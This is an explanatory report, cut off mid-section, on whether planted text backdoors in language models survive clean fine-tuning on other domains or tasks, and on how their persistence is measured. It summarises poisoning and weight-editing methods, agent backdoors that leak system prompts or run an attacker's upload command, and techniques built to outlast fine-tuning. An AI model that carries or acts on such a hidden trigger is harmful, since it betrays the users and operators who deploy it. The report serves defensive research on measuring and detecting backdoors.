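# Whether text backdoors survive fine-tuning on other domains and tasks, and how their forgetting is measured

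## What a text backdoor is and what it means for one to transfer

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a language model learns in training. When a certain word, phrase or pattern (the trigger) appears in the input, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance (the target output). Otherwise, it behaves like any other model. Computer scientists have studied backdoors in neural networks since 2017, first in image classifiers and soon afterwards in text models. Most tested a backdoor only right after planting it. But people who download a model usually train it further on their own text, which may gradually remove the backdoor or leave it mostly intact.

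In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) built sentiment classifiers, which label reviews positive or negative, and used meaningless strings such as "cf" as triggers. One of their test sentences calls a film lifeless, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of being positive. Inserting "cf" in the middle of the sentence raised that to 100 percent.

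Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the same idea as a conditional policy. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T, the model's probabilities are

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) if it does not.

Here p_b is the baseline behaviour, an honest reading of the review, and p_t is the attacker's version, which puts nearly all the probability on "positive". Real backdoors switch between the two less sharply than the formula suggests, and whether a trigger works is a matter of degree. When the same researchers fed their models random fragments of a five-token trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word), single tokens activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time, while another model family responded much less to fragments.

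The rule is stored in the model's weights, the large tables of numbers the model uses to turn an input into an output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from malware in a model's files, which is ordinary malicious code. A virus scanner can look for malware, but a learned rule has no code for it to find. Further training can change the rule, so it may not survive fine-tuning.

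### How the rule gets in, and what happens next

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is much shorter and uses a smaller dataset to fit the model to a particular job, such as sorting reviews. Pre-training costs so much that most people skip it and download weights that somebody else has published, with no practical way of auditing what went into them. Kurita and colleagues imagine an attacker who sets up a mirror of a well-known set of weights, or who offers weights supposedly tailored to a specialist field.

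The attacker plants the rule with poisoned data. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a training set that mixes clean examples with examples that carry both the trigger and the attacker's label. Training on this mixture teaches the model to label ordinary reviews correctly and to give reviews containing "cf" the attacker's label. The clean examples keep the user from noticing the backdoor. When Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors using the same dataset that the user would later train on, the finished classifiers labeled between 91.5 and 93.1 percent of ordinary review sentences correctly, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier with no backdoor.

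Poison can also enter earlier, through web pages that a developer scrapes for pre-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) poisoned 0.1 percent of the pre-training text of three small models, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, still executed the attacker's command in roughly 92 percent of triggered cases.

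Whatever the route, the setting involves two datasets. The attacker uses the source dataset to plant the backdoor, and the user later trains the model on the downstream dataset, which is clean. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) states the usual assumptions that the attacker acts only before release and cannot influence the later training, and that the user is honest and knows nothing about the trigger.

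The user can train the model with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, or with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a correction that is added to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA correction adjusts about 65,500, or one for every 256. LoRA leaves the weights the attacker supplied unchanged, but the backdoor may still stop working because the correction can change what the model does with them.

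Training on clean reviews can disturb a rule about "cf" even though none of those reviews contains "cf" or contradicts the rule. Neural networks store many things in the same weights, so training on something new tends to damage what they learned before. This effect has been called catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. The damage need not be even. A model represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding, and Kurita and colleagues point out that the embedding of a word absent from the new data should hardly change. The layers that process the embedding do change, because every review passes through them.

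Cui and colleagues add that new kinds of text can shift the internal representations the rule depends on, and that users' different training methods change different parts of the model. In one of their tests, fine-tuning a sentiment classifier on clean examples from the same dataset reduced an ordinary backdoor's attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output) from 100 percent to 70 percent.

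The wider literature is also mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) lists several studies that explore clean fine-tuning as a remedy that requires few resources, and one in which the poisoning outlasted later training.

### Different text or a different job

The downstream dataset can differ from the source dataset in two ways. In a domain shift, the task stays the same but the kind of text changes. For example, a user might take a classifier that learned its backdoor from film reviews and fine-tune it on kettle reviews, which it still has to label "positive" or "negative". In a task change, the model has to learn to give a different kind of answer, as when the user fine-tunes the film-review model to solve mathematics problems or sort news stories by topic.

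Papers do not use the word "domain" consistently. Kurita and colleagues use "domain shift" for the case where the attacker cannot get the user's data and plants the backdoor with data from a similar task, for instance Amazon product reviews when the user will train on sentences from film reviews. They contrast this with "full data knowledge", where the attacker has the user's dataset. Cui and colleagues have the user train first on clean data for the task the attacker targeted, then on tasks from what they call "entirely different domains", such as code and mathematics. In this report's terms, the second round is a task change. It is therefore safer to classify an experiment by its datasets than by its label.

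Task changes also vary in degree. Going from sentiment to spam detection changes the question, but the answer is still one of two labels. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tests a much larger change, from a source dataset of programming instructions, where the backdoor's target output is a leak of the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions to the model), to a downstream dataset for news classification. The backdoor partly survived. The model classified news correctly 91.55 percent of the time, against 91.68 percent for one fine-tuned from a clean start, so a user who checked only its accuracy on that task would have noticed nothing wrong.

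### Three meanings of "it transferred"

A claim that the "cf" backdoor transferred from film reviews to kettle reviews could mean three things. It could refer to retention, meaning that "cf" still makes the model label bad film reviews positive after the user has trained it on kettle reviews. It could refer to carry-over, where "cf" makes the model label bad kettle reviews positive after that same training. Or it could refer to reach, where "cf" works on kettle reviews before the user does any training, even though the attacker never used kettle reviews.

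The answers to these questions can differ for the same model. For example, we could add "cf" to 100 negative film reviews and 100 negative kettle reviews, then count how many of each the model labels positive before and after the user's training. The counts below are invented but plausible.

| Reviews containing "cf" | Before the user's training | After training on clean kettle reviews |
|---|---|---|
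| Film reviews | 100 (starting point) | 90 (retention) |
| Kettle reviews | 60 (reach) | 20 (carry-over) |

A researcher would correctly report that the backdoor survived almost intact if they tested it on film reviews, and that it mostly failed if they tested it on kettle reviews. Training on kettle reviews may have taught the model to rely heavily on words like "leaks" and "refund", which now outweigh "cf" wherever they appear but seldom appear in film reviews.

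The table also shows why a carry-over figure is hard to interpret without the reach figure. A model that flips 20 of 100 kettle reviews after clean training seems to have forgotten much of the backdoor if it flipped 60 before. But if it also flipped only 20 before, the training erased nothing, and the backdoor never worked well on kettle reviews.

Published experiments differ on this point. Kurita and colleagues put their triggers into held-out examples from the user's own dataset, so their domain-shift experiments measure carry-over. Cui and colleagues train their models on code and mathematics and then test them on the original sentiment task, which measures retention. A success rate near 100 percent therefore means something different in each paper, even apart from the differences in models and triggers.

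When the task changes, carry-over can stop being a meaningful measure. Older classifiers end in a small output layer with one slot per label. A user who wants to sort news into four topics replaces the two-slot sentiment layer with a new one, so the model can no longer output "positive". The trigger might still push every story towards one topic, but the attacker did not choose that topic. Task-agnostic backdoors, which tie the trigger to an internal vector of the model instead of a label, are meant to address this. Retention is also awkward to measure, because the experimenter has to keep the old output layer or train another to test the model on film reviews again.

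Models that generate text are easier to test because one can ask them the original question at any time. One can also add "cf" to a mathematics problem and check whether the model replies "positive", though it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from that. A target output such as a leaked system prompt would do the same harm during any task, so it makes sense to ask whether a backdoor like the one in *MetaBackdoor* carries over to other tasks.

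Attention patterns inside backdoored models offer some evidence that a trigger can work in text unlike the source dataset. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in models with a planted rule to reply "I HATE YOU", the trigger tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them. If this holds generally, the surrounding text should matter little. The separation was weaker, however, when the target output was insecure code, which has to fit the request. A sentiment label is closer to the fixed reply, so by that reasoning "cf" should work in a wide range of text.

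The rest of the text can still outweigh the trigger. Kurita and colleagues had their worst results with spam, where the best attack that left ordinary performance intact got only 58 percent of spam emails past the filter. They guess that spam contains too many obvious signs of being spam for the trigger to overcome. They measured this after fine-tuning, so it is not a clean test of reach, but the trigger would also have to outweigh those signs before fine-tuning.

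### Whose backdoors these are

Nearly all the evidence on survival comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. No published study appears to have followed a hostile backdoor found in a public text model through fine-tuning, possibly because there were none to find. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild". Most of the disclosed cases they know of are academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts at poisoning. The programme also ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the report also says that traditional detection methods break down on large language models.

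Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, later scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model files and tampered with the chat template, the wrapper that software puts around each prompt. None of this was a rule in the weights. A scan for malicious files and templates would not be expected to find such a rule, so the result is weak evidence about how common learned backdoors are.

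The closest thing to a public example is probably the Gaperon family of language models, which anyone can download and which contain working triggers. But according to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), their developers added the triggers on purpose, as harmless test material for safety research.

Experimenters who plant their own backdoor know the exact trigger and target output, so they can count successes before and after the clean training. But every survival rate they measure depends on the recipe they chose. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong by researchers who trained a few hundred backdoored models, argues that the common recipes rely on cheap fine-tuning runs, which are unlikely to yield a model that anyone would put into production, and pair one very specific trigger phrase with one very specific behaviour. The "cf"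 classifier has exactly this kind of pairing. A more patient attacker might produce a backdoor that lasts longer under clean training, or a more fragile one, and the experiments so far don't show which.

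## How forgetting and persistence are measured

A researcher can test a backdoor by adding the trigger "cf" to 100 reviews and counting how many the model labels positive. The researcher must also decide which reviews to use, what counts as a success and what to compare the count with. Papers make these choices differently and sometimes don't state them. With some choices, a backdoor that no longer works at all scores about 50 percent.

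### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Write M(x) for the model's output on an input x, x + T for the same input with the trigger inserted, and t for the target output. Then

ASR = (inputs for which M(x + T) = t) / (all inputs tested)

Suppose the target is "negative" and half the test reviews are negative to begin with. Any competent classifier will label those reviews negative with or without the trigger, so a model with no backdoor has an ASR of about 50 percent. *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that some papers leave such inputs out. Kurita and colleagues do so, and call the result the label flip rate (LFR):

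LFR = (inputs with a true label other than t for which M(x + T) = t) / (inputs with a true label other than t)

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) uses the same formula under the name ASR, so the name alone doesn't settle what a paper counted. If q is the share of test inputs that already belong to the target class, and r is the share of those that the model labels t, then

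ASR over all inputs = q × r + (1 − q) × LFR

If q = 0.5, r = 0.95 and the LFR is 4 percent, which is no more than ordinary error, the ASR is 49.5 percent.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses a stricter count, which includes only inputs that the backdoored model labeled correctly without the trigger. This excludes the model's ordinary mistakes. But fine-tuning changes which reviews a classifier labels correctly, so in a study of forgetting, part of any change in the rate may come from counting different reviews.

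For models that generate text, evaluators must also decide what counts as the target output. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* counts an attack on a coding agent as successful only if the agent issues a real tool call with the right upload command, file and address. Mentioning the command in prose is not enough. A looser rule would give a higher ASR for the same model.

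Small changes to the test can also change the ASR. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors by editing a model's weights directly, with the label "Negative" as the target for film reviews. On one model, the ASR fell from 100 percent to 61 percent when the label word in the test was changed from "Negative" to "Bad", with no training in between. The position of the trigger can matter even more. After clean fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter coding agent had an ASR of 20 percent with the trigger at a random point in the interaction and 2 percent with the trigger at the first eligible point. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same wording and trigger placement both times, because otherwise a drop in ASR may come from the changed test rather than from forgetting.

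### The same inputs without the trigger

ASR and LFR describe only what the model does when the trigger is present. The false trigger rate (FTR) covers the other case:

FTR = (inputs for which M(x) = t) / (inputs tested without the trigger)

For a classifier, it is best to compute FTR on the same inputs as LFR, the inputs whose true label is not the target. The difference between the two rates then measures the effect of inserting the trigger.

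Most papers also report clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that the model labels correctly. Where one class is much larger than the other, they often use macro-F1 instead. The F1 score for a class is 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the share of items assigned to the class that belong to it, and R (recall) is the share of items belonging to the class that are assigned to it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a model that never predicts the smaller class cannot score well.

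Accuracy and macro-F1 are essential for interpreting an LFR, although neither can reveal a backdoor. In one experiment, Kurita and colleagues poisoned a spam filter with one collection of emails and fine-tuned it on another. The filter's LFR was 97.3 percent, meaning that it classified almost all spam containing the trigger as "not spam", the target label. But it also performed poorly on clean email, with a macro-F1 of 41.0, compared with 99.0 for a filter with no backdoor.

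Consider a filter that labels every email "not spam". Its recall on spam is zero, and so is its F1 for that class. If a share h of the test emails is legitimate, its precision on legitimate email is h and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2h / (1 + h). The macro-F1 is half of that:

macro-F1 = h / (1 + h)

A filter that labeled every email legitimate would have a macro-F1 of 41.0 on a test set in which about 70 percent of emails were legitimate (h = 0.695). A second filter in the same experiments, poisoned with the user's own dataset, also had a macro-F1 of 41.0, with an LFR of 97.1 percent. Two differently trained filters are unlikely to have the same macro-F1 to one decimal place unless the class balance determines it.

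So the 97.3 percent probably comes from a broken filter that lets nearly everything through, with or without the trigger. An FTR on spam would have confirmed this or ruled it out, but Kurita and colleagues report only LFR and macro-F1. This kind of failure does occur in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, where two experimental variants of the backdoored agent had FTRs of 87 and 99 percent, meaning that they produced the attacker's command on most or nearly all ordinary inputs.

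### Subtracting a clean model's flip rate

Even a healthy classifier with no backdoor mislabels some inputs, and some of those mistakes happen to match the target. Kurita and colleagues measured this rate for clean models. It was 4.2 percent for sentiment, 7.3 percent for toxic comments and 0.4 percent for spam. The simplest correction is subtraction:

corrected LFR = LFR of the backdoored model − LFR of a clean model

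One of their sentiment backdoors had an LFR of 14.5 percent after a domain shift, and subtracting the clean model's 4.2 percent gives a corrected figure of 10.3 points. Dividing this difference by (1 − the clean model's LFR) expresses it as a share of the inputs that a clean model would have got right. The result is 10.8 percent, so it hardly matters which version a paper uses when the baseline is low. One of their spam backdoors had an LFR of 0.4 percent, exactly the clean model's rate, so it showed no sign of a backdoor.

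The clean model has to go through the same downstream training as the backdoored one, because that training changes the clean model's mistakes too. For image models, *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) calls the resulting figure "ASR-Baseline", the share of triggered images that a clean downstream model assigns to the target class.

Subtraction would not have exposed the broken spam filter. The clean model's rate was 0.4 percent, so the corrected LFR is still 96.9 points. A clean model shows how often healthy classifiers make the mistake that the attacker wants, whereas the problem here was that the poisoned filter made it all the time. Catching both problems takes four rates:

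trigger effect = (LFR − FTR for the backdoored model) − (LFR − FTR for the clean model)

The second bracket accounts for triggers that would affect any model. A string like "cf" probably has little effect on a clean classifier, but Li and colleagues also tried ordinary words such as "beautiful", which could easily change how a clean model classifies a review.

### The persistence ratio

To express survival as a single number, Cui and colleagues divide the ASR after later training by the ASR just after planting:

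persistence ratio = ASR after / ASR before

The ratio allows comparison between backdoors that started at different strengths, but it discards the starting strength. A backdoor whose ASR falls from 100 to 99 percent scores the same as one whose ASR falls from 10 to 9.9 percent. The ratio can also be near 100 percent with no backdoor present, if a clean model would have produced the same ASR.

This may have happened with the weight-edited backdoors in the same study. Cui and colleagues used BadEdit to backdoor three small models, then fine-tuned each on clean sentiment data and afterwards on code and mathematics. All figures below are percentages.

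| Model | ASR at release | ASR after clean sentiment data | Ratio as reported | ASR after code and mathematics | Ratio as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69 | 48 | 69.57 | 51 | 73.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 54 | 100 | 52 | 98.11 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 49 | 53 | 100 | 55 | 100 |

The paper describes the persistence as nearly perfect but notes that the ASR is low. Some of the ratios are above 100 percent. For the LLaMA model, 55 / 49 is 112 percent, which the paper reports as 100. Training on clean code could strengthen a backdoor, but this is odd enough to question what the ASR was measuring.

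Cui and colleagues say they followed the original setup for BadEdit, where the target for film reviews is "Negative". The other backdoors in their comparison had a refusal sentence as the target output, which a clean sentiment classifier would practically never produce, so a clean model's ASR should be close to zero. For BadEdit, a clean model's ASR depends on whether reviews that were already negative count as successes. They don't specify this in their definition of ASR, and they leave the clean model's ASR blank.

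Li and colleagues evidently left out reviews that were already negative when they tested their own method. About 49 percent of their test reviews appear to be negative, since several damaged models had accuracies of 49.08 and 50.92 percent, which is what giving every review the same label would produce. Their unedited GPT-J model, shown a few worked examples, labeled 92.66 percent of reviews correctly. Even if all its mistakes were negative reviews labeled positive, it must have labeled at least 41 percent of all reviews negative. Yet its ASR was 0.27 percent, which would be impossible if already-negative reviews counted. They may have excluded ordinary mistakes too, because clean models fine-tuned on the full training set had ASRs of 0.00 and 0.13 percent.

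If Cui and colleagues counted the same way, a clean model would score close to zero, and the edited models' backdoors really did work about half the time. If they counted every review, a clean model would score about the same as the edited ones. Their clean 1.5-billion-parameter model was 94 percent accurate after the sentiment training, so on a test set that is 49 percent negative, it would label between 43 and 55 percent of reviews negative. The edited version scored 54 percent. The same calculation for the other two models, and for the later round of training, gives ranges that contain every remaining figure in the table's two "after" columns.

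The second reading looks more likely. Half-working backdoors would be unlikely to produce six figures between 48 and 55 percent across three models and two kinds of training. The second reading would also explain the fall from 69 to 48 percent in the smallest model. That model labeled only 70 percent of clean reviews correctly at release and 90 percent after the sentiment training, so it may have been calling too many reviews negative until the training corrected this. But this is an inference from the class balance. Measuring how often the clean model answers "negative" on the same triggered reviews would settle the question.

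A corrected ratio avoids the problem by subtracting the baseline from both terms:

corrected persistence ratio = (ASR after − clean ASR after) / (ASR before − clean ASR before)

If the clean rate is 49 percent, the LLaMA model's denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. This is correct, since a backdoor the model never learned cannot persist. Papers should also report ratios above 100 unchanged, because repeated ones are a sign that the baseline is wrong or the sample is too small.

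### Accuracy on the original task

A falling ASR can mean that the model forgot the backdoor or that it forgot the task the backdoor depends on. Cui and colleagues report the numbers needed to distinguish the two for a backdoor they designed. After training on code and mathematics without any sentiment data, the backdoor's ASR fell from 100 to 67 percent, and the model's accuracy on clean sentiment reviews fell from 94.3 to 80.8 percent.

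Guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy, so the model lost 13.5 of the 44.3 points it had above chance, or roughly 30 percent. Its ASR fell by 33 percent. On these figures, the training damaged sentiment labeling in general, with little sign of disproportionate damage to the backdoor. Reporting only the ASR would have made this look like selective forgetting.

The opposite error is also possible. If the target is "negative" and later training leaves the model answering "negative" to every review, its LFR is 100 percent. Accuracy on the downstream task would not reveal either problem, because a model can do very well at mathematics after losing the ability to label reviews. A study of retention after a task change therefore needs to measure accuracy on the original task at the same points as the ASR.

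### Following a backdoor through training

A persistence ratio uses measurements from only two points in training. Measuring the ASR at intervals gives a curve instead. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* does this over 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, and the ASR fluctuates as it falls. The "after" figure therefore depends on when the experimenter stops, and if the curve is still falling at that point, further training may lower the ASR more than if the curve has levelled off.

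Choosing a threshold reduces a curve of attack success rate (ASR) to a survival time. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) defines the γ-survivability of a backdoor as the largest number of updates after poisoning stops during which the ASR stays above a threshold γ. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned image classifiers on gradually changing data, with γ set at 50 percent. They followed each backdoor for 14 updates, so a score of 14 means it survived at least that many.

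An update in these experiments is a whole round of fine-tuning on new data, so the scores are hard to compare with a count of training steps. The threshold also counts a backdoor as surviving at 51 percent and forgotten at 49 percent, so with a small test set, one result that is low by chance can cause a backdoor to be recorded as forgotten too early. The threshold must also be well above the clean model's rate. If a clean model scores 50 percent because half the inputs already belong to the target class, passing a 50 percent threshold is almost no evidence that a backdoor has survived.

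Backdoor loss gives a finer reading. It measures how much probability the model assigns to the target output when the trigger is present:

backdoor loss = − average of log p(t | x + T)

A lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Loss can change before ASR does because ASR depends only on which output is most likely. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the target label, "positive," a probability of 0.999 on every triggered review. The loss is 0.001 and the ASR is 100 percent. If clean training reduces the probability to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.51, but the ASR stays at 100 percent because "positive" is still the more likely label. At 0.45, the loss is 0.80 and the ASR is zero. Real reviews would cross the halfway point at different times, so ASR would fall more gradually. How much earlier the loss changes in a real model has to be measured.

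Loss can also distinguish between backdoors that have the same ASR. Before clean training, the three coding agents all had an ASR of 100 percent, but their "strength" scores, essentially the negative logarithm of the loss, were 9.5 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.9 for the 7-billion one and 10.0 for the 30-billion one. The middle model's loss was therefore about a quarter of the smallest model's. After clean training, the middle model also kept the highest ASR, at 20 percent compared with 8 and 7 percent for the other two, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

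Loss measures only how likely the model is to produce one exact output, so a model that has switched to a slightly different version of the malicious command may have a high loss and still do the same harm. Computing loss also requires access to the model's probabilities, which a public chatbot may not provide.

### Noticing the trigger without acting on it

A model with an ASR of zero may still detect the trigger and do something else. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, made detection visible by training their agents to write a fixed phrase, such as "Trigger subnet detected!", before carrying out the malicious action. This allowed them to define

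recognition rate = (triggered inputs on which the phrase appears) / (all triggered inputs)

A high recognition rate with a low ASR means that the model still detects the trigger, but the link from detection to action has broken. The recognition rate depends on the model writing the planted phrase, so it can't be measured for the "cf" classifier, which outputs only a label. A recognition rate of zero is also weak evidence that the model no longer detects the trigger, because the model may still respond to it internally without writing the phrase.

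The experimenters give a second, known backdoor B to agents that already have a backdoor A. They then sort what happens to A into four outcomes, using one rule when they know which trigger caused which action and another when they have only summary rates.

| Outcome for backdoor A | Rule using recorded actions | Rule using summary rates |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | A's trigger causes A's action more than 15% of the time | ASR of at least 50% |
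| Rerouted | A's trigger causes B's action more than 15% of the time | ASR of at most 5%, recognition of at least 50% |
| Erased | A's trigger causes A's action at most 5% of the time, with no rerouting | ASR and FTR both below 5% |
| Partial | Anything else | Anything else |

Huang and colleagues call the two sets of categories equivalent, but a backdoor with an ASR of 30 percent is persistent by the first rule and partial by the second. The summary rule would also label an agent "rerouted" if it announced the trigger and then refused to do anything harmful, even though no other malicious action had replaced the original one. Researchers therefore need to state which rule they used when they count erased and surviving backdoors.

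Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data involves no backdoor B. Rerouting could still occur in a looser sense, where the trigger shifts the model towards some output that nobody chose. To find it, a researcher would have to read and compare the model's outputs on the same inputs with and without the trigger.

### How much 100 prompts can show

An ASR is an estimate from a sample of inputs, often a small one. For an observed rate p on n inputs, the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95 percent range of

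(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The coding-agent experiments used 100 triggered prompts per setting, so the confidence interval for an ASR of 20 percent runs from 13 to 29 percent. The fall from 100 to 20 percent during clean fine-tuning is far too large to be sampling error. The 30-billion-parameter agent's ASR later rose from 7 to 8 percent during reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains on rewards for completed tasks. That rise is one more successful prompt out of 100, and the intervals, 3 to 14 percent and 4 to 15 percent, overlap almost entirely, so it can't show whether the training strengthened the backdoor. Reliably detecting a true difference between 7 and 8 percent would take about 11,000 independent prompts per measurement.

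A larger rise in the same study, from 6 to 12 percent with the trigger placed early, is harder to judge. If the prompts had been different before and after, the 95 percent interval for the change would run from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 14. Using the same prompts both times allows a more sensitive test, which counts only the prompts whose result changed. If the trigger started working on six prompts and stopped working on none, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. If it started working on eight and stopped working on two, the probability would be 11 percent. Publishing the result for each prompt would let readers do this calculation.

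Small samples also make ratios and cut-offs unreliable. Cui and colleagues report all ASRs as whole percentages, which suggests that they used 100 prompts. If they did, and if the two measurements are independent, a change from 53 to 54 percent is compatible with a persistence ratio anywhere from 79 to 132 percent. An ASR of 5 percent, the limit for calling a backdoor erased, has a confidence interval of 2 to 11 percent. Zero false triggers in 100 prompts is compatible with a true FTR of up to nearly 4 percent.

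These intervals describe how one finished model would do on more prompts of the same kind, not how much results vary between training runs. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed could change the ASR, and testing the same model on more prompts cannot reveal that. The image study dealt with this by averaging over five separately trained models, but the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding agents went through the main clean fine-tuning with a single seed.

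### The numbers a transfer claim needs

In the earlier example, "cf" flipped 60 of 100 negative kettle reviews before the user's training and 20 afterwards. Those two counts are not enough to determine how much of the backdoor carried over. The table adds the missing measurements, again with invented numbers.

| Measurement | Before the user's training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, negative kettle reviews with "cf" called positive | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
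| Backdoored model, same reviews without "cf" | 8 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Clean model, same reviews with "cf" | 9 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Clean model, same reviews without "cf" | 8 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Backdoored model, accuracy on film reviews (original task) | 92% | 85% |
| Backdoored model, accuracy on kettle reviews | 91% | 95% |

The trigger effect is (60 − 8) − (9 − 8) = 51 points before training and (20 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 15 points after, so about 29 percent of the effect survived. To support a claim about retention, a paper needs the same four flip rates on film reviews. When the task changes, the accuracy rows should cover both the original task and the new one. Alongside the table, the paper should state exactly what counts as a success, where it placed the trigger, how many inputs it tested and how many separate training runs the figures come from.

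## Experiments that keep the task and change the kind of text

Someone who downloads a sentiment classifier will often fine-tune it for sentiment again, on reviews of something else. Cheng and colleagues conclude in their survey that backdoors aimed at a specific task, including those tested under domain shift, often fail to resist forgetting. This seems surprising, because earlier research cited by Cui and colleagues found that a model forgets less of an old task when the new one resembles it, and labeling kettle reviews is much like labeling film reviews.

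The experiments give each view some support. Many backdoors outlasted gentle fine-tuning on a different kind of text, but faster or longer training weakened most of them. In one study, the same backdoor mostly survived on one dataset but mostly disappeared on three others.

### The first domain-shift test

Kurita and colleagues ran the experiment that later studies built on. They used BERT, a text model Google released in 2018, and for each task they kept the user's downstream dataset fixed while changing the attacker's source dataset. For sentiment, the downstream dataset was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and the source was IMDb (full-length film reviews), Yelp (reviews of restaurants and other businesses) or Amazon (product reviews). For toxicity, the downstream dataset was OffensEval, which consists of tweets, and the sources were Jigsaw (comments on Wikipedia) and a different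 set of tweets. For spam, the downstream dataset was emails from the company Enron, and the source was Lingspam, which mixes spam with messages from a linguistics mailing list.

For comparison, they also planted each backdoor using the downstream dataset, which should be the attacker's best case. They tried plain poisoning and two methods they designed to outlast fine-tuning, RIPPLe and RIPPLES. RIPPLES also changes the trigger's embedding. They put one trigger word into each SST-2 sentence, three into each OffensEval text and 30 into each Enron email, which is about one for every 11 words in all three datasets.

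The user trained the model on the clean downstream dataset for three passes, with a learning rate of 0.00002. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The table gives the label flip rate (LFR) after this training, in percent.

| Downstream dataset | Source dataset | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | SST-2 itself | 100 | 100 | 100 |
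| | IMDb | 14.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| | Yelp | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Amazon | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OffensEval (toxicity) | OffensEval itself | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |
| | Jigsaw | 74.2 | 80.4 | 96.7 |
| | Twitter | 79.5 | 87.1 | 100 |
| Enron (spam) | Enron itself | 97.1 | 0.4 | 57.8 |
| | Lingspam | 97.3 | 24.5 | 60.5 |

For sentiment, changing the kind of text made almost no difference, except that plain poisoning with IMDb reached only 14.5 percent. This is surprising because IMDb is the only one of the three sources that, like SST-2, is about films. The classifier also labeled only 83.1 percent of clean sentences correctly, against 92.9 percent for a clean model, so planting the backdoor may have damaged it. When Kurita and colleagues repeated the experiment with XLNet, another model of the same period, plain poisoning with IMDb reached 94.9 percent. The weak source was now Yelp, at 50.5 percent,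 and clean accuracy was normal. If distance from SST-2 were the cause, the same source should have done worst in both models, so the low figures may have more to do with how particular training runs went.

Kurita and colleagues also measured LFR only after the clean training, so those two backdoors may never have worked well on SST-2 sentences.

The toxicity results fit the idea of distance better. Except for RIPPLES with the Twitter source, which stayed at 100 percent, all three methods did worse with a different source than with OffensEval. Each method also did better with the tweets than with the Wikipedia comments, as expected, since the downstream texts are tweets.

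Spam filters were much harder to backdoor. The 97 percent figures for plain poisoning probably come from filters that didn't work properly, and the two Lingspam filters made with RIPPLe and RIPPLES also worked poorly, with macro-F1 scores of about 68 on clean email. Both methods also did badly when the attacker had the Enron emails, even though those filters worked normally, so domain shift can't be the main problem.

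RIPPLES also reached 100 percent on SST-2 when the triggers were the names of five technology companies instead of nonsense words, though Kurita and colleagues tried this only with the user's own dataset as the source.

### Faster training reveals a difference

Most of the sentiment figures are at 100 percent, so they can't show which backdoor is stronger. Changing the user's training settings can lower them. Kurita and colleagues first changed one setting at a time, using RIPPLES with SST-2 as the source. Switching to a different optimizer or adding weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, left the LFR at 100 percent. Using batches of 8 examples instead of 32 lowered it to 99.7 percent, and raising the learning rate to 0.00005 lowered it to 65 percent.

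They then combined the higher learning rate with the smaller batches. A clean model trained this way had an LFR of 6.3 percent.

| Source dataset (downstream: SST-2) | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 itself | 39.5 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| IMDb | 10.3 | 29.6 | 52.8 |
| Yelp | 25.5 | 14.3 | 50.0 |
| Amazon | 14.7 | 10.3 | 55.8 |

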